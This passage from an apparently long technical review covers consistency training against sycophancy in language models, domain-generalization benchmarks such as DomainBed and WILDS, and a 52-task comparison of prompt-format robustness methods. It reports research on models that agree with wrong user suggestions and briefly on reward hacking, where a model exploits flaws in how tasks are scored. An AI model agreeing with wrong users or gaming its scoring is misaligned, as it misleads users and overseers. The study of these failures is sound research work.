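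A model that ignores the cue completely minimizes the objectives of all four methods. BCT's loss on cued prompts is lowest when the model gives each answer with the same probability as on the clean prompt. ACT's loss is zero when the activations match those on the clean prompt, and AttCT's is zero when the attention weights match. RMCT's objective is met when the answer rates match. Each target comes from the clean prompt, so it cannot depend on whether the cue is right.

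Including some correct cues in the training data does not change this. In Gupta and colleagues' data, 239 of the 1,213 cues named the correct answer. BCT's target differed from the cued answer on 144 of those 239 questions for Gemma and 114 for Llama, so BCT often trained the models to reject a correct suggestion.

Ignoring the cue was also close to the best policy on these data, since the suggestions were right only 20% of the time, about as often as random guesses. Ignoring correct cues becomes a fault when users' suggestions are informative. The model then shows excessive invariance, like the image classifiers that kept calling a digit a 3 after it had been changed to a 5.

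Gupta and colleagues also tried two kinds of BCT target that take the cue into account. One applied Bayes' rule as above, assuming the user is right 80% of the time. The other used the correct labels to keep the model's answer if it was right, replace a wrong answer if the cue was right, and drop the remaining questions. On Gemma, the ratios were 1.45 and 1.06 respectively, compared with 1.26 for standard BCT. Both variants preserved more of the influence of correct cues, but also of wrong ones. On Llama, neither clearly reduced how often the model followed wrong cues. Taking the cue into account mostly weakened the training's effect, at least for this form of fine-tuning on small models.

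Other ways of reducing sycophancy have similar drawbacks. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), a model trained only to resist wrong arguments lost its ability to accept correct ones, while training it to do both gave the best overall accuracy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares many models, with and without simple countermeasures such as warnings in the system prompt, and finds that those that agreed less with users also tended to use helpful new information less. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that agreeing with users and using new information rely on overlapping neurons and attention heads, which may make the two hard to separate.

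### Cues in other places and of other kinds

Gupta and colleagues also varied the cue's position. The numbers below mark the four positions, using the plant question as an example. All the training cues were at position 1.

```
(1) What do plants need to make food?
(2) A: only sunlight  B: water and sunlight  C: only air  D: only water
(3) Reply with one letter.
(4)
```

The table shows how much of the original tendency to follow wrong cues each method removed at each position. A negative number means the tendency increased.

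| Model and training | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1% | 88.5% | 40.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0% | 79.1% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2% | 78.4% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4% | 91.8% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
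| Llama, RMCT | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

The effect mostly disappears when the cue comes after the options, except for RMCT on Llama. RMCT on Gemma only appears to be another exception, because the trained model answered D to more than half of the test questions without a cue, and a model that favours D will seem to resist every cue for another letter. Under a stricter count that allows for this, its figures are 18% and 10% for positions 3 and 4.

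Among cues that had similar effects on the original Llama, ACT removed 82% of the effect when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. The pattern is therefore not explained by cues after the options being stronger to begin with. Wording mattered much less than position, since suggestions before the options lost about as much influence in new words as in words used for training. Research on image corruptions found that what looks similar to people may not be similar to a network, and moving a suggestion to the end of a prompt seems to be an example.

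One possible reason is that these models process text in order, so the tokens of the question can pick up information from the cue only if the cue comes first. Training can suppress this effect. A cue that comes after the question must affect the answer by a more direct route, which the training rarely covered.

Varying the cue's position during training, as Chua and colleagues did in their original recipe, changes where BCT works. Gupta and colleagues tested this by placing each training cue at random in one of the four positions. At position 4, BCT removed 93% of wrong-cue following on Gemma and 55% on Llama. But on Llama, its effect at position 1 fell from 72% to 38%. Correct cues still lost more influence than wrong ones on both models, and Gemma's accuracy without a cue was 36.9%, down from 45.4% in the original model.

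Training worked less well on the five other kinds of cue than on the trained cue, and in some cases that are not visible in the averages, it made models follow the cue more often. After BCT, Gemma followed an argument for a wrong option 82% of the time, up from 74%, and Llama did so 74% of the time, up from 51%. RMCT transferred best, although much of its lead over BCT on Gemma came from the preference for D. In a separate check with the original settings, RMCT cut switching on the trained cue from 65% to about 36%, compared with a fall to about 14% in the logs released by Imran and colleagues.

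These results do not contradict the near-zero figure that Gautam and colleagues reported for AttCT. Their test used new questions but the same cue wordings as in training, so it did not measure transfer to new kinds of cue.

### The heads that carry the cue

Consistency training could work by removing the mechanism through which a cue affects the answer, or by weakening it. Gupta and colleagues had earlier identified a few attention heads that transmit much of this effect. Some attend to the cued letter, and others pass its effect on to the answer. These heads already do this before instruction tuning.

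After each kind of training, Gupta and colleagues collected the errors that cues still caused and replaced the activations of these heads with their values on the clean prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, whereas doing the same to random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. In the original models, replacing the activations of these heads corrected 82% of the errors on Gemma and 65% on Llama. Most of the remaining errors therefore still depend on these heads, much as adversarial training left hidden attributes recoverable from a network's features.

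For ACT and AttCT, the main change is in the layers before the heads that carry the cue. Gupta and colleagues copied the trained attention weights into the original model one block of layers at a time. Copying either of the two blocks before those heads reproduced about half to three-quarters of the improvement, while copying the layers after them reproduced at most 8%. RMCT also changes weights outside attention, so this test could not locate its effect.

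Two earlier studies concluded that BCT changes a model differently from the methods that match internal states. Irpan and colleagues found that BCT moved the activations on paired prompts further apart, while ACT hardly reduced BCT's loss. Gautam and colleagues found that BCT shifted internal features in a different direction from ACT and AttCT. Methods that differ in these ways can still leave a model using the same heads.

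Later fine-tuning can undo some of the benefit. After 125 steps of training on harmless instructions, Llama with RMCT followed wrong cues of the kind used in its RMCT training 19% of the time, up from 4%. But the same fine-tuning raised the original Llama's rate from 56% to 70%, so much of the increase seems to be a general effect of further training.

### Models that were already sycophantic

A clean reply is a good target only if the model behaves well on clean prompts. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied models for which this was doubtful. They first fine-tuned models on examples in which a user correctly proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The trained models then confirmed wrong proposals as well.

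Consistency training then made the models more sycophantic. ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points on average but lowered it in 7 of 20 runs, so its effect was not statistically significant. Africa and Mani say their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because their own models' replies to clean prompts were often already sycophantic, and training reinforced this. The explanation is incomplete, because their example of a clean prompt contains no proposal to agree with. The sycophancy might instead appear as praise and reassurance, which were typical of the sycophantic replies.

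Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in versions of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, but the average change was close to zero in the instruction-tuned versions. The same training reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. ACT lowered the rate of reward hacking by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it takes much the same form in every reply, whereas reward hacking varies from one prompt to the next. Voting among templates similarly reinforces the errors that most templates share.

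### The case for consistency training

These methods are easy to keep up to date because the model generates its own targets. A developer who changes the model or its behaviour guidelines can generate new targets from the current version instead of rewriting a dataset. Irpan and colleagues compared BCT with fine-tuning on old replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on the old replies lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on clean questions from 90.3% to 66.4%, whereas BCT lowered it only to 89.1%.

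Accuracy on clean questions also stays largely the same. In the experiments of Chua and colleagues, it was 62.9% before training and 61.5% after BCT, about the same as for the control. In the main test of Gupta and colleagues, no standard method lowered it by more than 5 points, but in a larger test BCT lowered Gemma's accuracy from 59.6% to 51.2%.

Clean questions contain no cues, so testing on them cannot detect excessive invariance to cues. Chua and colleagues found a sign of this problem when BCT lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes exactly. Detecting it more generally requires testing the same questions with both correct and wrong cues, in several positions.

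Preventing it probably requires a different training objective. Gupta and colleagues point to a reinforcement learning method in which cues are right half the time and the model earns a reward for the correct answer, whatever the cue suggests. Models trained this way kept their performance when the cue was right. However, the method needs known correct answers, which consistency training was designed to do without.

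## The DomainBed benchmark and ordinary training

In domain generalization, a model learns from labelled examples in several domains and then has to work in a new domain without having trained on any data from it. By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for doing this with image classifiers, but they had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different rules for choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under the same conditions and found that none clearly beat ordinary training.

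### Nine methods in one test

Their software, DomainBed, covers seven image datasets. Two are artificial: Colored MNIST, whose domains differ in how well colour predicts the label, and Rotated MNIST, whose domains are angles of rotation. The other five contain ordinary pictures. In PACS, for instance, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each method and dataset, the procedure was:

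1. Hide one domain and train on the rest.
2. Train 20 networks with random hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate and the weight of an invariance penalty.
3. Choose one of the 20 settings.
4. Measure accuracy on the hidden domain.
5. Repeat with each of the other domains hidden.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. They compared three rules for step 3. Training-domain validation picks the settings with the highest accuracy on spare examples from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation leaves each training domain out of training in turn, measures accuracy on it, and picks the settings with the best average. Oracle selection picks the settings with the highest accuracy on the hidden domain itself, which a developer could not do in practice.

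The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets. CORAL and MMD match the features of different domains statistically, without an adversary.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Domain-adversarial, within each answer | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
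| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by as much as one point under any rule. Most of IRM's deficit in the first column comes from one large dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% and ordinary training scored 41.2%. Ordinary training also beat the best published result on each of four datasets, such as PACS (85.7% against 84.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not take this as a refutation of earlier work, because the other methods might also improve with better networks and tuning.

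Ordinary training can tie with other methods and still work poorly. On DomainNet, the models it produced were wrong more than half the time, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether its results are as good as possible or "simply as bad as every other alternative".

### Choosing settings without the test domain

On Colored MNIST, the rule for choosing settings decides whether IRM appears to work:

| Rule | Ordinary training | IRM |
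|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% |

These figures are averages over three tests, each with a different domain hidden during training. In the original dataset, colour matches the label for 80%, 90% and 10% of the images in the three domains, and shape matches it for 75%. If the 10% domain is hidden, colour matches 85% of the training labels, so an ordinary network relies on colour and gets about 10% right in the test. If either of the others is hidden, colour matches only 45% or 50% of the training labels, so the network has to use shape and can reach 75%. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53%, close to the measured 52.0%.

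IRM can therefore help only when the 10% domain is hidden. In that case, a network that uses colour is right on 85% of held-out images from the training domains, and one that uses shape is right on 75%. Training-domain validation thus favours networks that use colour, and with them the settings under which the IRM penalty has the least effect. Leave-one-domain-out validation hides one of the three domains for the test and leaves out another for validation, so each network trains on a single domain and IRM has no second domain to compare it with.

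The oracle result shows that some of the 20 settings produced fairly robust networks, but a developer would have no way to recognize them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its hyperparameters. A rule for choosing them, like the method itself, must rely on an assumption about how the new domain will differ from the old ones.

Tuning does not explain the results on the other datasets. Without Colored MNIST, ordinary training averages 70.7% under oracle selection and IRM averages 69.0%, so IRM would not have come out ahead even if the best settings had been known.

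### Hospitals, cameras and reviewers

The changes of domain in DomainBed are partly artificial, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would normally collect some labelled cartoons. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS*, a set of ten datasets in which the changes arise in practice, such as a move to a new hospital or a new camera. They chose hyperparameters on domains separate from both the training and the test domains. The table shows six of the ten datasets. The measure differs between rows, and for reviews it is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

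| Task | Domains | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species (F1) | Cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 |
| Tumours in tissue (accuracy) | Hospitals | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Land use (worst region) | Years and regions | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 |
| Review ratings (10th percentile) | Reviewers | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 |
| Code completion (accuracy) | Code repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 |
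| Toxic comments (worst group) | Groups mentioned | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 |

IRM did worse than ordinary training on every dataset where Koh and colleagues tried it except the toxic comments dataset. They attribute the gains of IRM and CORAL on that dataset to their own software, which sampled more examples from the rarer groups when training with these two methods. Ordinary training with balanced classes later scored 66.6 on the same task, about the same as IRM, which supports this explanation.

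Koh and colleagues also found that choosing hyperparameters on domains left out of training worked at least as well as choosing them on the training domains, whereas in DomainBed it worked worse. One possible reason is that WILDS has many more domains. When a dataset has 323 cameras, leaving some out for tuning loses little, and those left out probably resemble the test cameras. DomainBed's datasets have few domains, which can differ as much as cartoons do from photographs.

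The later result on toxic comments comes from *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, in which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets. They could then test domain-adversarial training as Ganin and colleagues designed it, usually with unlabelled data from the test domains. It scored below ordinary training on all six datasets where they applied it, although three of the gaps were smaller than one point. The largest differences were on tumours (68.4% against 82.0%), chemical activity (20.4 against 28.3) and estimates of wealth from satellite pictures, where the correlation with true wealth fell from 0.49 to 0.33. Label shift may explain part of the wealth result, because countries differ in wealth and matching their features would hide those differences.

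A software error is an unlikely explanation, because the same implementation beat ordinary training on a standard test of the shift from photographs to sketches. It did not do so on shifts between hospitals and between countries.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks and called the gains of specialized methods over ordinary training marginal. For sentiment, the best of these methods scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%. The gains were larger on other tasks, up to 8.3 points for detecting faults in motors (78.2% against 69.9%). But the method that did best on kitchen videos with sound, beating ordinary training by five points, scored slightly below it on the motor task.

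One of the specialized methods, JAT, applies gradient reversal to each kind of input and to the combined features. It beat ordinary training by 0.5 to 4.1 points in average accuracy on every combination of dataset and inputs in the main comparison. This is the most favourable result for domain-adversarial training among these benchmarks, though JAT was rarely the best method.

### Larger networks, augmentation and pretraining

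Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their ordinary networks did well because of a larger design (ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18), strong augmentation and careful tuning. *ERM++* (2023) supports the general point by further improving DomainBed's version of ordinary training, which it beats by 15% when the network is a vision transformer, a newer design.

Sagawa and colleagues tested augmentation by training ordinary networks with and without it. On tumour images from a new hospital, augmentation raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, although repeated runs varied by about seven points. It included random colour changes, which imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue. Augmentation added less than two points on animals and land use, and made no difference on wealth. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features, which helps if the features removed are the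 spurious ones. Ordinary training may therefore be hard to beat partly because it already includes some pairwise invariance.

Pretraining can also supply useful features before any training on the task. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) froze the image encoder of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, and trained only a linear classifier on its features. With the large version of CLIP, this reached 98.6% on PACS, the same as the best specialized method. Ordinary training in DomainBed had reached 85.7% with a smaller network that was fully trainable.

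CLIP's training data came from the web, however, and probably included many sketches and cartoons. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task does not address pretrained weights, and calls for reducing the risk of leaking information about the test domain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that when other researchers retrained CLIP on natural images alone, its performance in unfamiliar domains fell to about the level of models trained only on ImageNet. Some of the apparent robustness of large pretrained models may therefore come from having seen the test domains. On WILDS, many of the ordinary models did much worse in new domains even though they started from pretrained weights.

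### One best classifier for every domain

Invariance methods may also have little to correct in these datasets. A dog has the same label in a photograph and in a sketch, so one rule for labelling pictures can be the best possible in every domain. Zhu and colleagues call such a rule a universal Bayes classifier and prove that, where one exists, knowing the domain cannot reduce the lowest achievable error. A flexible enough network can then learn the rule from pooled data. If the label probabilities for each picture are also the same in every domain, the raw picture already satisfies predictive invariance, and the IRM penalty has nothing to remove.

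The condition describes the best possible classifier, but training may produce a different one, as in the example of the cow on the beach.

When the best rule differs between domains, ignoring the domain has a cost. Suppose that two equally large groups of people label a sentence, and that 80% of one group call it positive while 80% of the other call it negative. A model that does not know the group is wrong half the time, whatever it answers, while a model that knows the group is wrong only 20% of the time. Zhu and colleagues give general limits for this gain:

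E[γ · D] ≤ (error without domain information) − (error with it) ≤ P(D = 1)

D is 1 when the best classifiers with and without domain information give different answers and 0 when they agree. The margin γ is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers once the domain is known. In the example, γ is 0.6 and the classifiers disagree half the time, so the gain must be between 0.3 and 0.5, and it is exactly 0.3.

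In an experiment on sentiment, Zhu and colleagues added a short profile of the person who labelled each sentence, including details such as their age and where they grew up. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 90.5%, while IRM, without the profile, scored 48.1%. This gain is surprisingly large and may depend on this dataset. For ratings of Amazon products, adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%. On PACS, where one rule fits every domain, adding a description of the picture's style raised accuracy by 0.4 points with a small version of CLIP and not at all with the large one.

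### Keeping domain information

Son and colleagues argue that removing domain information from a pretrained model also destroys useful features. Their method, CLIP-DCA, keeps the information in the encoder and tries to make only the classification independent of it. They add a second output, the domain head, and train it to recognize 512 artificial styles, such as pixel art. Another loss penalizes correlation between the domain head's output and the output used for classification.

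They first used gradient reversal to remove information about DomainNet's styles from CLIP, to approximate a model not trained on its test domains. They then fine-tuned it on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. The last column shows results for the same training with extra captioned pictures.

| Fine-tuning | Average accuracy, ImageNet only | With captioned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | – |
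| Ordinary | 43.6% | 49.0% |
| Domain-adversarial | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| CLIP-DCA | 48.6% | 52.1% |

Domain-adversarial training did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning in both columns, while CLIP-DCA did better. The correlation penalty seems essential, because training the model to recognize styles without it scored 49.1% with captioned pictures, almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Uncorrelated outputs can still share information in more complicated ways, so the classification may not be fully independent of style.

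In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about outlining organs and tumours in medical scans. They divide the input into stable features, whose link to the answer is the same in every domain, and unstable ones, whose link varies. They prove that if the unstable features add any information within each domain, a model restricted to the stable ones cannot match the best predictor for that domain. In Colored MNIST, shape alone gives at most 75% accuracy, but colour could give 90% in a domain where it matches the label for 90% of the images.

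The proof compares the stable features with a predictor that uses information about how the unstable features behave in each domain. A developer with no labels from a new domain lacks this information. In the 10% domain of Colored MNIST, a model could also reach 90% accuracy using colour, but only if it reversed the relationship between colour and label.

Their method, MaskGen, therefore gives the model both the original scan and stable features from a frozen pretrained network, rather than trying to work out the new link. It hides some of these inputs at random during training so that the model cannot rely on the scan alone. For brain tumours, the overlap between predicted and true outlines on validation data was 41.3 out of 100 with only the stable features, 41.7 with both inputs and no hiding, and 47.2 with both inputs and hiding. On three of the six datasets, using both inputs without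 hiding was worse than using the stable features alone. In tests on new domains, MaskGen beat ordinary training on the scans in all six datasets, by 1.7 to 23.2 points.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the problem

Many of the benchmarks may not contain the spurious features that IRM is meant to remove. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that, apart from Colored MNIST, the DomainBed datasets focus on changes of domain rather than spurious correlations. It makes a similar objection to the satellite images in WILDS, where the test set comes from later years but does not reverse the correlations in the training data.

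Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) develop this objection in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. On popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate in familiar domains are usually more accurate in new ones too. If spurious features did much harm, the models that exploited them best would do badly in new domains. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the pattern to test sets in which the spurious correlations do not change in harmful ways, and conclude that these benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to.

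Averages can also hide the problem within a test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks and found groups of similar examples on which the usual pattern breaks down. A dataset's average hides these groups much as a prompt template's average accuracy hides changes in the answers to individual questions. Because the researchers looked specifically for such groups, finding them does not show how often a model would meet them in use.

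This defence explains why invariance methods might fail to help on DomainBed, but it does not show that they help elsewhere. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that they are most suitable when the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly between domains, as colour does in Colored MNIST. On one version of that dataset, IRM beat ordinary training by three points with 500 training examples but by only one point with 2,000. More data would not close the gap in the original version, where colour is the better predictor during training. Even there, IRM needed settings chosen using the test domain.

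### Predictions for prompts

Any method for making language models robust to prompt wording should be compared with ordinary training on varied prompts, using the same questions and the same tuning effort. If the baseline were trained on a single template, gains from the variety of prompts would be wrongly attributed to the invariance term. DomainBed's results suggest that the extra gain from the term will usually be small and that the best method will change from task to task. A later comparison on 52 tasks tests this directly. Gains should also be smaller for larger models, because their pretraining has already covered many layouts.

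Accuracy on the training templates does not measure how well a model handles new ones. In the invented dataset of exam and chat prompts, relying on the template raises accuracy on those two templates. A developer who used that accuracy to choose the weight of an invariance penalty would therefore tend to choose a weight too small to prevent this reliance. If every question appears in every template, relying on the template gives no such advantage, but a model that handles only the training templates can still score as well as one that also handles new ones.

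A better procedure would use one set of templates for training, another for tuning and a third for the final test. Results from WILDS suggest this works when there are many templates and the tuning templates differ from the training templates in the same ways the test templates do. With only three templates, each set would contain one, so a method that compares training environments would have nothing to compare. The final test also needs templates in which any spurious link from training is absent or reversed, or it could miss the failure that invariance is supposed to prevent. A common exam layout would be a weak test of how the model handles unfamiliar templates, because it probably appeared in the model's pretraining data.

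The work on CLIP suggests making only the model's choice of answer independent of the template. Its features would keep information about the template, because the model needs it to choose the form of the reply. Training that removes this information from the features should do worse.

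## A comparison of prompt-robustness methods on 52 tasks

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for handling prompt formats on the same models, tasks and formats. Before then, researchers had mostly tested each method separately, much as they had with methods for image classifiers before DomainBed.

### Models, tasks and formats

The comparison covers eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The 52 tasks come from Natural Instructions, a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks with human-written instructions. The comparison uses 33 classification tasks and 19 multiple-choice tests, whose subjects include mathematics, logic, reading comprehension and harassment detection. Each task supplied 1,000 test questions.

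A format combines six components: the capitalization of headings, the separator after a heading, the spacing between parts, the gap between an option's label and its text, the style of the labels, and the punctuation around them. Here are two formats for a shortened version of the plant question:

```
Question: What do plants need to make food? A) only air B) water and sunlight Answer:

QUESTION- What do plants need to make food?
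1.   only air
2.   water and sunlight
ANSWER-
```

The listed values allow roughly 100,000 combinations for a multiple-choice task. Seleznyov and colleagues measured accuracy and spread over ten formats per task. To compare a method with the baseline on one model, they calculated the difference in spread on each of the 52 tasks and used a t-test to check whether the average difference was zero.

### Six ways of handling a format

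- Few-shot prompting, the baseline, places two solved examples before the question. The examples stay the same throughout and have the same format as the question.
- Batch calibration averages the model's scores for each answer over a batch of unlabelled questions, to estimate how strongly the prompt favours that answer. It subtracts this average from the scores for each question before choosing an answer.
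- A template ensemble puts each question into five formats. It averages the resulting probabilities and chooses the answer with the highest average.
- Sensitivity-aware decoding also runs the model on altered copies of the prompt, in which random tokens replace 15% of the original ones. It lowers the score of answers whose predictions vary greatly between copies.
- Fine-tuning on varied formats trains the model on correctly answered questions, each repeated in several formats. It uses LoRA, so only a small set of added weights changes.
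- Fine-tuning with a consistency loss trains on pairs of formats for the same question. It adds the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions to the ordinary loss, as Qiang and colleagues did for voice-assistant requests.

Batch calibration comes from Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*. In the version that Seleznyov and colleagues used, the corrected score of answer y to question x is:

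log P(y | x) − (average of log P(y | x′) over the questions x′ in the batch)

For a yes/no question, this means answering "yes" if the log-odds, log[P(yes)/P(no)], are above the batch average. Suppose four questions have log-odds of 2, 1, −1 and −2 in one format, and another format lowers all of them by 1.5, to 0.5, −0.5, −2.5 and −3.5. Without calibration, the answer to the second question changes from "yes" to "no". With calibration, the thresholds are the batch averages, 0 and −1.5, and every answer stays the same.

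The correction cancels the effects of the format only when they are equal for all questions. Sadrieh found that variation across templates comes mainly from effects that differ between questions.

In the original tests on 13 tasks, batch calibration raised the average accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 66.2% to 74.4% and that of the larger PaLM 2-L from 75.2% to 81.1%. But it lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy by about three points on two paraphrase-recognition tests. About ten unlabelled questions were enough for a good estimate.

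### Higher accuracy without a smaller spread

The table compares three of the methods with few-shot prompting.

| Method | Accuracy | Models with significantly lower spread |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Higher on all eight models | 6 of 8 |
| Template ensembles | Lower | 4 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Much higher | 1 of 8 |

Fine-tuning on varied formats significantly increased the spread on one model and made no significant difference on the other six. Correct answers in the training data can raise accuracy in good and bad formats alike. If the range of accuracy across formats rises from 50–60% to 70–80%, the spread is still 10 points, although a user with the worst format gains 20 points.

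In the comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues, fine-tuning on varied formats rarely reduced spread below that of few-shot prompting. They do not report results for a model fine-tuned on a single format, so the comparison does not show how much the variety of formats contributes.

In the appendix, Seleznyov and colleagues report that adding the consistency loss to format variation gave lower accuracy and higher spread than format variation alone on every model compared. They trained all the fine-tuned models with default settings, whereas Qiang and colleagues had tuned the weights in their loss for each dataset, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

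Template ensembles lost accuracy because averaging is sensitive to a single bad format. If four formats give the right answer a probability of 0.55 and the fifth gives it 0.05, the average is 0.45 and the ensemble chooses the wrong answer, even though four formats were right. *Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024), which proposed the method, had already noted that one poor template can harm the whole ensemble.

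Sensitivity-aware decoding ranked last for predictive performance. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (Lu, Schuff and Gurevych, 2023), the original work on the method, reported mixed results. On the inference test RTE, the method's best setting raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model from 37.6% to 53.1% with one prompt, but lowered that of Flan-T5-11B from 87.0% to 82.3%. The 52-task comparison used a simplified version with random token replacements, so the low rank may not apply to the original method.

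A model's sensitivity to prompt format also depends on how it gives its answer. Seleznyov and colleagues compared greedy decoding, in which the model writes its reply by choosing the most likely token at each step, with ranking the listed answers by probability. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across formats, in percentage points, for three of the eight models.

| Model | Accuracy, written reply | Standard deviation | Accuracy, ranking | Standard deviation |
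|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 16 | 66% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 5.5 | 63% | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63% | 7 | 67% | 2 |

Ranking was more stable on all eight models. Ranking allows only valid answers, so some of the variation in written replies may come from answers in the wrong form, as Hua and colleagues found with rigid scoring. On mathematics problems that need long written solutions, however, a poster by Seleznyov and colleagues reports that the more stable way of choosing tokens depended on the model, and that one could be twice as sensitive as the other.

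### Unbalanced answers and unfamiliar data

Batch calibration works best when all the answers are about equally common. To test it when they are not, Seleznyov and colleagues removed examples until one answer was correct for 90% of the examples in each task. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the correct answers. Accuracy would be misleading because a model could score 90% by always giving the most common answer. The table gives each method's average rank, where 1 is best.

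| Method | Original tasks | One answer 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Batch calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Few-shot prompting | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Template ensembles | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | 4.3 | 4.0 |

All the methods did worse on the unbalanced tasks, but batch calibration's performance dropped most and fell below that of few-shot prompting, because it subtracts the average log-odds from each answer's. Suppose, for example, "yes" is correct for nine of ten questions, and the model's log-odds for "yes" are 3 for four of those nine, 1 for the other five, and −3 for the "no" question. Without calibration, all ten answers are right. Subtracting the average, 1.4, changes the five answers with log-odds of 1 to "no", which leaves five of the ten right.

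The method treats the true frequency of "yes" as if it were a bias in the prompt. Calibrating each format separately gives every format the same average log-odds, which is a weak form of distribution invariance. It therefore does harm under label shift, as domain-adversarial training does.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues also describe a version that can limit the damage by multiplying the correction by a strength γ, chosen for its accuracy on labelled data. In the example above, γ = 0.5 lowers the threshold to 0.7, and all ten answers are right again. On their 13 tasks, this version raised average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%.

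The compositional test, one of two other tests of fine-tuning, used new combinations of format components that had appeared separately in training. The new combinations had little effect on accuracy or spread. Seleznyov and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of handling them may have been hidden because fine-tuning had not consistently improved robustness to begin with. The test also included no new kinds of component.

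The cross-domain test used familiar formats, but the training questions came from Open Hermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written tasks. Seleznyov and colleagues kept about 50,000 examples with answers of at most 20 characters. After this training, accuracy fell below that of few-shot prompting. The researchers acknowledge that other data or settings might work better. Still, the result shows that the large accuracy gain depended on training with questions from the test tasks.

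### Larger and newer models

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, two much larger models, on ten of the tasks. For these models they used a template ensemble that takes a majority vote instead of averaging probabilities, because users of commercial models often can't see the probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy | Spread | Accuracy with vote | Spread with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
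| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points | 74.2% | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points | 62.5% | 1.8 points |

GPT-4.1 was only two points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but its spread was about a sixth as large. Accuracy alone therefore does not explain robustness on these tasks. The spread on some tasks was larger than the averages, reaching 8 to 10 points.

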